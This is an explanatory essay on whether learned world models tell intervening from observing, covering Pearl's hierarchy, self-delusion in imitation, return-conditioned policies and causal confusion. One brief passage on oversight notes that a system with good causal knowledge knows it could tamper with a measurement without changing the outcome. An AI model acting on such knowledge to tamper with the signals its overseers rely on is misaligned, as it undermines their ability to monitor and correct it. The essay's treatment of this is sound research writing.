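# Do learned world models distinguish intervening from observing, and why does it matter for oversight?

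## What is the difference between seeing something happen and making it happen?

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, often given an action. A robot has one if it can predict where a block will end up when its gripper pushes left. Loosely speaking, a language model has one if it can predict how an experiment came out. Researchers apply the phrase to simulators, next-frame predictors and whatever a large generative model has learned about the world, and Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, complain that it "often names an ambition more than a well-specified object". Any of these systems can correctly predict how things usually go and still be wrong about what an action would do.

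A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system has observed so far. World models mostly learn from records of a person or machine acting. The behaviour policy is the rule that chose those actions, such as a human driver's habits or the policy of an earlier version of the same robot. Imitation learning fits a new policy to an expert's recorded actions. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to give higher probability to the actions the expert took. In reinforcement learning, the system acts for itself, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its policy toward actions that led to more reward.

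### A barometer

Suppose a storm comes on 30% of days, and a barometer reads low on 90% of stormy days and 10% of calm ones. Then 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of all days are stormy with a low reading, 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 are calm with a low reading, and

P(storm | low) = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79.

Now somebody opens the case and pushes the needle down with a finger. The chance of a storm is still 30%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as P(storm | do(low)) = 0.3, where do(low) means that something outside the system sets the reading to low, regardless of the weather. The 0.79 is an observational prediction, and the 0.3 is an interventional one.

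Both numbers are correct. A model fitted to years of weather logs should output a 0.79 probability of a storm when the needle is low, and anyone planning a picnic should trust it. That probability becomes misleading when someone uses it to choose an action. In the same logs, a storm accompanies a high reading only 0.03/0.66 of the time, or under 5%, so a planner that used the logs to choose actions would hold the needle up and predict that this would prevent most storms. Collecting more logs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

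### Cutting the arrows

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. The simplest graph for the barometer is storm → needle. If a graph has no loops, the joint probability is the product of each variable's probability given its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), so here P(storm, needle) = P(storm) × P(needle | storm).

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define an intervention as replacing the mechanism that normally sets a variable with a constant. On the graph, that means cutting every arrow into the variable. In the algebra it means deleting the variable's own factor and leaving the rest alone, which gives the truncated factorisation:

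P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), with the product running over every variable except those in x.

Here paᵢ stands for the values of variable i's parents, and any outcome that contradicts x gets probability zero. For the barometer, deleting P(needle | storm) leaves P(storm), which is 0.3. In a more realistic graph, air pressure drives both the needle and the storm. Air pressure is then a confounder, a variable that influences both x and y and so makes them correlated beyond any effect of x on y. The probability of a storm after setting the needle is still 0.3, because neither graph has an arrow from the needle to the weather.

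Acting on the barometer has no effect, but other actions can do harm. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of the resistant patients, 95% have hypertension, and none of the other patients do. Physicians give a drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without. The drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills everyone else who takes it. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

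In the clinic's records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody were, 40% would. The drug lowers survival, yet it looks helpful in the records because the behaviour policy (the physicians' prescribing rule) tends to give it to people who were likely to live anyway.

The misleading correlation runs along the path drug ← hypertension ← resistance → survival. Pearl's term for such a path is a back door, since it enters the drug node through an arrow pointing into it. Nobody recorded resistance, but hypertension sits on the path, and comparing only patients with the same hypertension status blocks it. The back-door adjustment formula then averages over the whole population:

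P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z),

where z is a measured variable, or set of variables, that blocks every back-door path and that x does not itself affect.

| | Share of all patients | Share of those who took the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 24% | 74% | 100% | 70% |
| No hypertension | 76% | 26% | 2% | 31% |

The clinic's 74% comes from weighting the "with the drug" column by the mix of people who took the drug. To get the correct interventional answer, 25%, we weight that column by the mix in the population instead, using only numbers from the records.

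The same table can also be used to evaluate new policies, which is closer to what a planner needs. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) treats a change of policy as an intervention that replaces one rule for choosing x given z with another. If the physicians treated exactly the patients with hypertension, survival would be 0.24 × 100% + 0.76 × 31%, or about 47%, which is higher than if they treated everyone, treated no one, or kept to the clinic's existing practice (44%).

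### When seeing is enough

Observing and intervening often give the same prediction. If a coin decides who takes the drug, nothing about the patient influences the choice, so there is no back door and P(y | x) equals P(y | do(x)). Kori and Russo consider a world model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Its prediction counts as interventional if the actions were random, or if the state includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. They also require that every action have some chance of occurring in every state, and that the recorded outcome of an action be the one that would have followed if the action had been set from outside. Otherwise, the model's output is "only a predictive conditional".

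So the same network, trained with the same loss, can be causally right or wrong depending on who generated its data and how much of what they knew is visible to the network. A planner that conditions on actions without seeing what prompted them will treat its own choices as evidence about the circumstances that usually led to those actions in the data. Randomising all the actions would fix this, but as Rezende and colleagues point out, a behaviour policy that ignores the state needs an enormous amount of data before it reaches the situations worth learning about.

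### The ladder, and what data cannot settle

Pearl sorts causal questions onto three rungs: seeing, doing and imagining. In the drug example, survival is 74% likely among patients who took the drug (seeing), but would be 25% likely if everyone took it (doing). Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it (imagining). This last figure answers a counterfactual question, and no experiment can measure it directly because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Pearl explains in the note *3 layer causal hierarchy* that randomised trials can estimate the effects of doing something, but answering a counterfactual question requires knowing the equations that determine how each variable responds to its causes, or at least some properties of those equations.

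Bareinboim and colleagues classify supervised learning as seeing and reinforcement learning as doing. Pearl places reinforcement learning slightly below doing. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that it sits at "level one and three-fourths", because a system that has tried two chess moves can compare them, but without a causal model it can infer nothing about a third move or about combining two interventions. Trained networks often guess well about moves they have never tried, so Pearl's claim is best read as being about what can be guaranteed without a causal model.

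The formal result behind the ladder is the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved for structural causal models. A structural causal model consists of one equation per variable and a probability distribution over background factors. If we draw a model at random from any smooth distribution, then with probability one the facts on a lower rung don't determine all the facts on the rungs above it. The result for seeing and doing is stronger. For every structural causal model, there is another that generates exactly the same observational data but predicts different effects of interventions.

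A second model of the barometer is easy to build by reversing the arrow, so that the needle causes storms. With P(low) = 0.34, P(storm | low) = 0.79 and P(storm | high) = 0.045, this model reproduces every frequency in the weather logs. Under it, P(storm | do(low)) is also 0.79, so forcing the needle low would make a storm more likely. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes the general point that the joint distribution of two variables is not usually enough to determine which causes which. People reject the reversed model because they know how barometers work, which they did not learn from the logs.

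A more flexible learner does not avoid this problem. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) extends the theorem to causal models whose equations are neural networks. Such networks can match any structural causal model on all three rungs, but they are also flexible enough to match the true model on the first rung, observation, while getting the higher rungs wrong.

The theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference, as a footnote to it warns. In the drug example, observational records plus a graph gave the right answer. When the graph is known and every common cause is measured, every interventional distribution follows from observational data. When a confounder is hidden, the graph and observational data may not be enough. Bareinboim and colleagues build two models with the same graph and the same observational data in which P(y | do(x)) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.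 *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that correct causal assumptions also guarantee nothing about interventions if the model has the observational frequencies wrong. In the table above, someone with a perfect graph who thought half of all patients had hypertension would estimate survival under universal treatment at about 51% instead of 25%.

### Does text escape the theorem?

A language model learns from a fixed body of text and doesn't intervene on anything during training, but the text can describe interventions that other people made. A sentence reporting that researchers halved a dose and the fever returned records an intervention, even though the model didn't perform it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that data can be passive, in that the learner had no hand in producing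 it, without being observational. Pearl argued roughly in 2018 that deep learning could never get past seeing, but by 2023 he had changed his mind about text. He told Mackenzie that his proof had overlooked the possibility that the training text might itself contain causal information.

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) accepts the same premise but concludes that language models only recite causal facts that other people worked out, along with any falsehoods in the text. A person can learn that altitude lowers temperature by collecting measurements from mountains and inferring the mechanism, or by reading an encyclopedia article. The paper argues that language models do the second, exploiting what it calls a "loop hole" in the theorem. Pearl had a similar reservation about the 2023 version of ChatGPT. With prompting, it correctly explained that a prisoner before a firing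 squad would still have died if one rifleman had not fired, but Pearl expected it to need the same prompting again on a vaccination problem with the same structure.

Everyone in this exchange agrees that text carries information from the higher rungs. They disagree about whether a network learns a method from that text or only the sentences, and the theorem doesn't settle this. It does still imply that if a system's training data contain only correlations about some process, with no experiments, explanations or analogous cases, then fitting those data perfectly does not determine what an intervention on the process would do. Any correct answer has to come from the learner's built-in assumptions or from luck.

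### Two senses of "distinguish"

Whether a learned world model distinguishes intervening from observing can mean two things, and people slide between them.

The behavioural sense concerns whether a model's predictions stay correct when the way actions are chosen changes. Rezende and colleagues call a model that fits the data causally correct with respect to a set of interventions if it remains accurate after any intervention in that set. Causal correctness is therefore always relative to particular interventions. For example, a model of the clinic might be right about treating everyone with hypertension but wrong about changing the dose.

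The representational sense concerns whether some structure inside the model stands for causes rather than correlates, and whether the model's answers depend on it. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested both senses in one toy system. They trained a small transformer on strings in an invented language describing interventions and counterfactuals in four-variable causal models. The transformer answered counterfactual questions almost perfectly, even about causal models for which it had seen only noisy intervention records. They could also read many of the causal arrows from its internal activations. In a worked example, when they overwrote one arrow, the transformer's answers changed to match the edited graph.

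A network trained entirely on randomised trials will predict the effects of those treatments correctly without representing the difference between seeing and doing, because its data contained no such difference. If it is then given ordinary hospital records, it may well treat them like trial data. A model can also have the ability to tell seeing from doing and not use it. In *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026), small language models often followed a misleading correlation in their context despite having been trained on interventions.

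Nearly every question that matters to an overseer, meaning whoever decides what a system may do, is about the effect of an intervention, such as what happens if the system takes a certain action or someone switches it off. The logs available for answering these questions were collected under an earlier behaviour policy, and a model can predict them accurately but still get the new case backwards, as happened with the clinic's records. Better causal knowledge can also create a risk for the overseer. A system that knows the barometer needle does not affect the weather also knows that it could tamper with the needle without changing the storm.

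## When does a model mistake its own action for evidence?

World models built for planning usually take an action as one of their inputs, but that alone doesn't make their predictions interventional. The training data determines whether a model predicts P(y | a), the outcome when an action is observed, or P(y | do(a)), the outcome when the action is imposed. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a function from a state and an action to the next state. It argues that this function matches Pearl's do-operator "by construction rather than by emergence", and favours world models over language models on that basis. The next paragraph of the paper concedes that a world model trained only on passive data may still learn spurious correlations, which undermines most of that claim.

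### The bear in the forest

Rezende and colleagues show the problem in a game small enough to check by hand. An agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6, or it can visit a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly. It sees which bear it is and then hugs it or runs away. Hugging the teddy earns a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. Even an agent that always makes the right choice in the forest averages 0.5 there, so it should stay at home.

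Suppose the agent learns a model that predicts reward from the sequence of actions alone, such as "forest, hug", and leaves out the bear. In the past, the agent hugged 90% of the teddies it met and 10% of the grizzlies. So 90% of the hugs in its log went to teddies, and the average reward after "forest, hug" is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85.

If the agent decides in advance to hug whatever it meets, half of its hugs will go to grizzlies, and its average reward will be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. A planner using the learned model compares 0.85 with 0.6 and wrongly leaves home.

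The model has fitted its data perfectly. Someone who reads in the log that the agent hugged a bear should bet that it was a teddy. The planner makes the same inference from a hug it is only considering, before there is any bear to know about. In symbols, with b for the bear and π for the behaviour policy, the model learns

P(r | forest, hug) = Σ_b P(b | forest, hug) P(r | b, hug), where P(b | forest, hug) ∝ P(b) π(hug | b).

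The interventional prediction uses P(b) alone as the weight. The extra factor, π(hug | b), describes the agent's old habits, and it makes the learned value depend on how good those habits were:

| Teddies hugged | Grizzlies hugged | What the agent earned per forest visit | Learned value of "forest, hug" | True value of "forest, hug" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.275 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
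| 90% | 10% | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The model is accurate when the agent hugs at random, and it becomes less accurate as the agent's choices improve. Once the agent makes the right choice more than about 73% of the time, the planner leaves home. Rezende and colleagues found the same pattern in calculations for 500 randomly generated policies, where the models were unrealistically optimistic if the agent behaved well and overly pessimistic if it behaved badly.

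Planning further ahead also makes the problem worse. The third row gives an average reward of 0.425 after "forest" alone, which correctly forecasts what happens if the agent goes to the forest and carries on as before. The error starts with the second action, which the agent chose after seeing something that the model leaves out. In the experiments, the faulty model misled the planner only when the search was deep enough to include that second choice. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned model of this kind, performed surprisingly well in games of chance. Rezende and colleagues attribute this partly to its use of the one-step values, which are correct. This protection is incidental and weakens as the search relies more on longer sequences.

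### What the policy saw and the model did not

In general, a variable is a confounder for a model if the behaviour policy used it to choose an action and the model does not condition on it. The bear influenced both the hug and the reward, so it opens a back-door path between them.

The formula above also shows why randomised actions or a full view of the state remove the problem. If the agent hugs every kind of bear equally often, π(hug | b) is the same for all b and cancels. If the model takes the kind of bear as an input, it doesn't have to average over kinds, and the agent's past behaviour affects only how much data the model has about each one. But a camera feed doesn't give a driving model the full state if the human driver in its training data could also hear a siren.

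Generating a full image for every imagined step is slow, and most of the image doesn't affect the decision. Many planners therefore use partial models, which roll forward from the starting state using actions alone and predict only rewards or other quantities of interest. This is harmless in a deterministic world, where the starting state and the actions determine what the policy saw along the way. Partial models go wrong when random events happen between actions. Rezende and colleagues note that a medical model of this sort could learn that leaving the hospital makes people healthier.

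The repair is to give the model a small summary of the policy's observations. The designers of a reinforcement learning agent control its internal computation, so they can record a variable z that carries all the influence of the agent's observations on its action. One choice of z is the action the agent intended before the training procedure added random exploration. This z plays the same role as hypertension in the clinic example. The causally correct partial model learns how likely each intention is and what follows each combination of intended and executed action. To plan, it samples an intention, lets the planner pick an action, and predicts the result.

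In the forest, suppose the 90% and 10% describe the agent's intentions, and exploration occasionally makes it do the opposite. When the agent intended to hug, the bear was a teddy 90% of the time, so hugging is worth 0.85. When it intended to run, the bear was a teddy 10% of the time, so hugging is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35. Each intention comes up half the time, so hugging regardless is worth

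0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25,

which is correct. The best forest plan available to the model is to follow the intention, worth 0.425, and the planner stays at home. Had the old policy been terrible, the planner could have done the opposite of each intention and earned just as much. The exploration is essential, because without it the log would contain no hugs that followed an intention to run, and the model could not learn the −0.35.

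The repair also worked with neural networks. In a 3D maze where food appeared at random on the left or the right, the agent found food too often in the ordinary partial model's simulations, and about half the time in the repaired model's. In a simplified Pac-Man, planners using the ordinary model scored visibly lower than those using the repaired one, though every model was trained on data from the same policy.

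The guarantee covers only changes in the agent's policy, not other changes to the environment. It also requires access to the policy that produced the data. A company that trains on recordings of human drivers, for example, cannot log what each driver intended or what else they knew.

### Self-delusion

Unlike the planner in the forest, a sequence model has no separate model to query about actions. Engineers train it on transcripts of an expert's actions and observations, and it then acts by sampling an action the expert would probably have taken next. Each sampled action goes back into the model's input, alongside the observations.

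*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the mistake with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the transcripts, without being told where the prize is, correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model acts in the expert's place and samples "open box 1", it predicts a prize with certainty, because box 1 always held the prize when the expert opened it. It would predict a prize with the same certainty if it sampled "open box 2", although the true probability is 1/2 in either case.

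Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion: the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that followed, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The first formula includes P(a | θ), the chance that an expert who knew θ would have acted this way. An action is evidence about θ if the expert chose it, but not if the model chose it without knowing θ, so the second formula drops this term. Both formulas keep P(o | θ, a), so a model using the second can still learn from the results of its action, but not from having taken it.

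With only one box to open, the observation settles the question, but over many steps the error can outweigh the observations. Ortega and colleagues tried a row of five slot-machine arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A noisy expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator, with no idea which arm is best, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Under the second formula, the probability that arm 3 is best falls from 20% to about 8%. Under the first, it rises to 33%. The pull multiplies the odds in favour of arm 3 over any other arm by 6, because the expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any other, while the failure only divides them by 3. Each losing pull therefore doubles the odds, so an arm that never paid out would look better after every pull.

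In three runs of twenty pulls that used the first formula, one imitator found the best arm, one mostly pulled a bad arm, and one pulled the same bad arm nineteen times while winning five times. In three runs that used the second formula, every imitator had mostly settled on the best arm by the end. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic behind them is general. Acting on the second formula amounts to Thompson sampling, a standard method in which the agent draws a hypothesis in proportion to its current probability and acts as if it were true.

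This fault arises because the expert could observe things that the imitator cannot. It differs from the fault of imitators that copy nuisance signals they can observe.

### Training it away

Dropping a factor from an explicit formula is easy, but a neural network trained on transcripts provides only P(next | everything so far), in which θ does not appear. Ortega and colleagues propose two kinds of training signal instead. For observations, the network predicts what the environment will do, and the loss compares the prediction with what happened (factual teaching). For actions, the network predicts the expert's action, then samples and carries out its own. The expert, who knows θ, then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the loss depends on the probability the network gave to the expert's action (counterfactual teaching). The network's own action stays in the history.

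After enough of this, the network has seen many histories containing actions that it chose without knowing θ. These actions carry no information about θ, so the network learns to give them no weight as evidence. In the ideal case, it converges to P(next action | do(past actions), past observations).

The method needs an expert on call, which is expensive. A fixed set of demonstrations is not enough, because once the network's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that begins with the network's action does not help, since its expert may have faced a different θ. More data would not solve this, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues described the offline case as an open problem.

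Delusion arises only in some settings. If the imitator can see θ, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. If its observations soon reveal θ, the false evidence has little effect. This probably explains why plain imitation works as well as it does in many domains. If the action determines the hidden fact, as when someone fills the boxes after the choice, updating on the action is correct. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the causal graph.

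### Do language models do this?

People often write from knowledge that they leave out of the text. In training data, the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" mostly comes from people who had seen a menu, so it is good evidence that cheeseburgers are available. If a language model writes the same sentence as a guess, the sentence is not evidence of anything, but it looks identical in the model's input, so the model can mistake it for evidence. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps bringing up cheeseburgers after a customer has twice told it that the menu is tacos. They also warn that adding a model's output to the next training corpus would reinforce its delusions.

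That dialogue was invented, and the recent evidence on real models is indirect. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested whether models distinguish their own text from other text. A model would have to do this before it could treat its own words as interventions. They measured the entropy of next-token predictions, which is how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Five instruction-tuned models read their own and one another's answers to the same twenty prompts, and each had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had only been pretrained, showed almost no such difference.

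The developers of OLMo-3 32B released checkpoints from several stages of its training, which makes it possible to trace where the ability came from. It appeared with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, so a model doesn't need to train on its own actions to recognise them. At that stage, it worked only when the text was in the assistant's turn of a conversation. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, extended it to other positions. Reinforcement learning then widened the gap modestly.

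Recognising its own text does not show that a model discounts that text as evidence. Self-delusion would also lower entropy after the model's own words, because each confident guess would narrow the range of hidden facts the model considers, as it did with the slot machines. A decisive test would compare how strongly a model relies on a claim after guessing it with how strongly it relies on the same claim from a user in a position to know. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not run that comparison.

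In theory, reinforcement learning should help. A model that trains on its own episodes chose every action in them using only the history in its input. Given that history, its action carries no information about θ, so P(a | θ) cancels and a network that fits these data learns the right update. Rezende and colleagues list the same exception for partial models, which are correct when the simulated actions come from the policy that generated the data. Fine-tuning on answers written by better-informed people should have the opposite effect, because it recreates the situation with the knowledgeable expert. The entropy results do not settle the empirical question of how these effects balance in a current language model, after pretraining on an enormous amount of human text.

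### Mistaking luck for skill

The Decision Transformer, a popular design from 2021, turns reinforcement learning into sequence prediction. It trains on recorded episodes to predict the next action from the situation so far and the total reward, or return, that the episode went on to earn. To get good behaviour, the user enters a high return and the model predicts the actions that an agent usually took in episodes that turned out this well.

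Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails when outcomes involve chance. In their gambling game, one action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. Suppose the training data come from an agent that chose at random, and the user asks for a return of 1. Of the episodes that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third were lucky gambles. The model copies that mixture and earns

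(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17,

although a guaranteed 1 was available. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, give a starker case: one action pays 10 for certain, and another has a 1% chance of paying 100. A model asked for 100 takes the gamble every time and averages 1.

This is the same error as hugging the bear, except that the false evidence comes from the goal. A return of 100 in the log implies that the dice fell well, but a user typing in 100 as the goal doesn't affect the dice. Ortega and colleagues remark that choosing a goal is itself an action, so conditioning on it supplies false information about hidden facts.

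Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect fit, a model of this type reliably achieves a goal if and only if learning that an episode reached the goal would not change the predicted effects of any action in it. Returns usually fail this test in games of chance, because high returns correlate with good luck. More data does not help. In a version of the puzzle game 2048, the return-conditioned model was no better at reaching the requested return when trained on all five million frames than when trained on 5% of them.

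The remedy is to replace the return with a quantity that depends only on what the agent did. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, sorts episodes into clusters, and an adversarial training signal penalises any clustering that helps predict how chance events turned out. ESPER then labels each episode with the *average* return of its cluster and trains the policy on those labels. In the gambling game, ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0, while the Decision Transformer's best was −0.02. In the game 2048, ESPER won about 80% of games and the Decision Transformer about 60%. Conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of imitating successful episodes, also scored 1.0 at gambling and won about 70% of games at 2048. So the flaw comes from conditioning on outcomes, and other ways of learning from the same fixed data can avoid it.

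Yang and colleagues impose a stricter requirement. Their policy chooses actions based on a learned code for the future, and training forces that code to add no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and current action already give. They prove that the average return of a policy trained this way matches the return predicted for its code, assuming that the data reflect the real environment's dynamics and that training leaves no error. In a two-armed test, the better arm won 90% of the time, but the data collector pulled it only 10% of the time. The data therefore contained equally many wins from each arm, so a model conditioned on winning chose between them at random. The constrained policy chose nearly optimally after 1,000 samples. On FrozenLake, a grid game with slippery ice, its advantage was largest when the recorded play was poor.

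This weakness went unnoticed for a while because the usual benchmarks (simulated robots and Atari games) are almost deterministic, so repeating the actions that once led to a high score usually leads to it again. This isn't true of conversation, driving and most other real tasks.

An agent that reads its actions as evidence can underestimate its chances as well as overestimate them. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes "predictor-policy incoherence", which can occur when the training data contain a few episodes from an excellent policy among many from a poor one. For example, a chess sacrifice might win 90% of the time for the one player in a hundred who knows how to follow it up, and 20% of the time for everyone else. In the records, it would win about 21% of games. A predictor asked for a win would instead choose a quiet move that wins half the time, even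 if the predictor could have played the follow-up. The hidden variable is the player's skill, and the model infers from the sacrifice that a weak player probably made it.

### How large is the gap?

Two recent papers examine what an agent loses by relying on observational predictions. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) studies world-action models, a popular design in robotics. These models first predict a future, often as video, and then infer the action that goes with it. Because the prediction comes first, they might seem to be planning.

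Yu proves that in the ideal case it is only imitating. With h for the history, y for the future and a for the action, such a model samples y from P(y | h) and then a from P(a | h, y). Averaged over futures, that gives

Σ_y P(y | h) P(a | h, y) = P(a | h),

which is exactly what behavioural cloning learns. The equality assumes that both systems have the same data and inputs, that each fits its data perfectly, and that the world-action model samples futures in proportion to their probability instead of picking out the best one. With finite data, predicting video may still produce a better imitator. But the system never compares what would happen under different actions, which is what a planner does with an interventional world model.

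One can also use the two parts of the same network to calculate P(y | h, a) for any action that appears in the data. This equals P(y | h, do(a)) if the history leaves out no confounder. Yu shows that this condition matters by describing a demonstrator who sees a hidden coin and picks action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. In one world the action determines the outcome, and in another the coin does. Both worlds produce identical recordings, but setting the action to 1 guarantees outcome 1 in the first world and produces that outcome only half the time in the second.

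Yu also calculates how much regret (the shortfall from the best possible policy) missing interventions can cause in an even simpler case. The demonstrator always takes action 0, which gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. No method that learns from the recordings alone can guarantee a regret below 1/4, which is the level reached by choosing between the actions with a coin toss. A perfect imitator's worst-case regret is 1/2. Trying action 1 once reduces it to zero. The regret in this example comes from an untried action rather than a confounder. Because the result is a worst case for a constructed pair of worlds, it does not predict how much reward a typical robot would lose.

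Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, study confounding directly, in agents that coordinate several services. A retail agent might see payment updates followed by shipments thousands of times and still predict wrongly what happens when it changes a payment itself, because some unrecorded factor had been driving both. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, they prove a lower bound on the squared error that the best possible observational predictor makes when the agent intervenes:

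interventional error ≥ γ² ‖V μ‖².

Here μ is the shift in the predictor's implied average for the hidden factor when the agent sets the action instead of observing it. V maps that shift to the affected service, and γ is the strength of the influence. The bound applies to a predictor that has already learned the observational distribution perfectly, so more logs cannot lower it. The error can grow, shrink or cancel out as it passes from one service to the next.

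In a simulation under these assumptions, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the observational model's squared error from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model given the true causal graph stayed at about 0.04. In another test, the gap between the two models fell by about half, from 0.254 to 0.132, as the observed action became a better indicator of the hidden factor. This is the linear version of Ortega and colleagues' point that delusion matters less when the observations reveal the hidden factor.

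Song and Cai also tested language-model agents, but those results are harder to interpret. Their causal system completed 49.6% of household tasks in the text-based environment ALFWorld, compared with 37.3% for an agent whose world model learned from sequences alone. On retail customer-service tasks in τ-bench, the figures were 54.9% and 33.3%. But the causal system also checks the prerequisites of each proposed action and can block it, which would help an agent even without confounding. An agent given the true causal graph without these checks completed only 42.5% of ALFWorld tasks, close to the 41.8% for an agent with no world model. On τ-bench, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of an agent with the true graph from 45% to 75%. The agent benchmarks mostly measure whether a language model uses the causal information it is given, rather than the effect of confusing observing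 with intervening, which the simulation measures.

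## Why do learned policies and reward models rely on the wrong cause?

An imitator can fail through self-delusion when the expert knew something the imitator cannot observe. It can also fail when it observes everything the expert used, because it may rely on other things it observes. This second failure is an example of causal confusion, which means relying on something that correlates with the right action or reward instead of on what causes that action or reward.

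### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two networks are trained to drive by behavioural cloning from the same recordings. The first gets images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

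A made-up example shows why a network would learn this. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second, the driver makes one five-second stop every minute, and the light follows the brake with a delay of one frame. The driver is then braking in 50 of the 600 frames recorded each minute. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it is right 99.7% of the time. A network that brakes for pedestrians but gets one frame in a hundred wrong is right 99% of the time. The first rule therefore scores better on the recordings, but it would never stop the car on the road, because the light stays off until something else presses the brake.

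In these recordings, P(brake | light on) is 49/50, or 98%. But switching on the light by hand would not make the driver brake, so P(brake | do(light on)) is about 8%, the share of the time the driver spends braking anyway.

Engineers usually check a model on held-out demonstrations, which are recordings kept out of training. This check cannot reveal the problem, because the light follows the driver's foot in those recordings too. Once the network is driving, the light follows the network's own actions instead. This difference between the conditions of training and those of use is called a distribution shift.

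To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained imitators on five standard tasks and gave some of them an extra input, the expert's previous action. The tasks were MountainCar (a car that must rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where the extra input appeared as a small digit on the screen. The imitators without the extra input had the same architecture and demonstrations, and their scores approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. The imitators with it either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely, even though their error on held-out demonstrations was close to zero. In Pong, the extra input improved the imitator's predictions of the expert's held-out actions but lowered its score in the game.

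De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results from Dequan Wang and colleagues that show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues trained imitators in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and one version also received a history of the car's own recent positions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the held-out actions, so lower is better.

| | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
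|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 ± 1.8 | 6.5 ± 5.7 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 ± 0.8 | 3.4 ± 2.6 |

The collision figures vary too much to be strong evidence on their own, but every driving measure got worse as prediction improved. A history of positions contains useful information, such as the car's speed, but it also shows what the driver has just been doing, which strongly predicts what the driver will do next.

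### Finding the cause by experiment

De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy in which the imitator tests different hypotheses about what the expert was responding to and discards the wrong ones.

The first stage trains one network to act on every possible guess about which input features influence the expert. With n features, there are 2ⁿ such guesses, called candidate causal graphs, and each is represented by a string of n ones and zeros. During training, the program picks a string at random, blanks out the features marked zero, and gives the network the remaining features and the string. The network learns to predict the expert's action from these inputs. If the features in the car example were the pedestrian and the brake light, the network would contain four policies: one that uses both, one for each feature alone, and one that uses neither.

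In the second stage, they find out which policy works, in one of two ways:

- **By trial.** The program picks a string, lets that policy run for an episode and records the total reward. A linear regression estimates how much each feature helps or hurts, and the program then favours strings with higher estimates. The policy that watches only the brake light would earn little and soon drop out.
- **By asking the expert.** The program collects situations in which the candidate policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do in them. It keeps the string whose policy best matches the answers.

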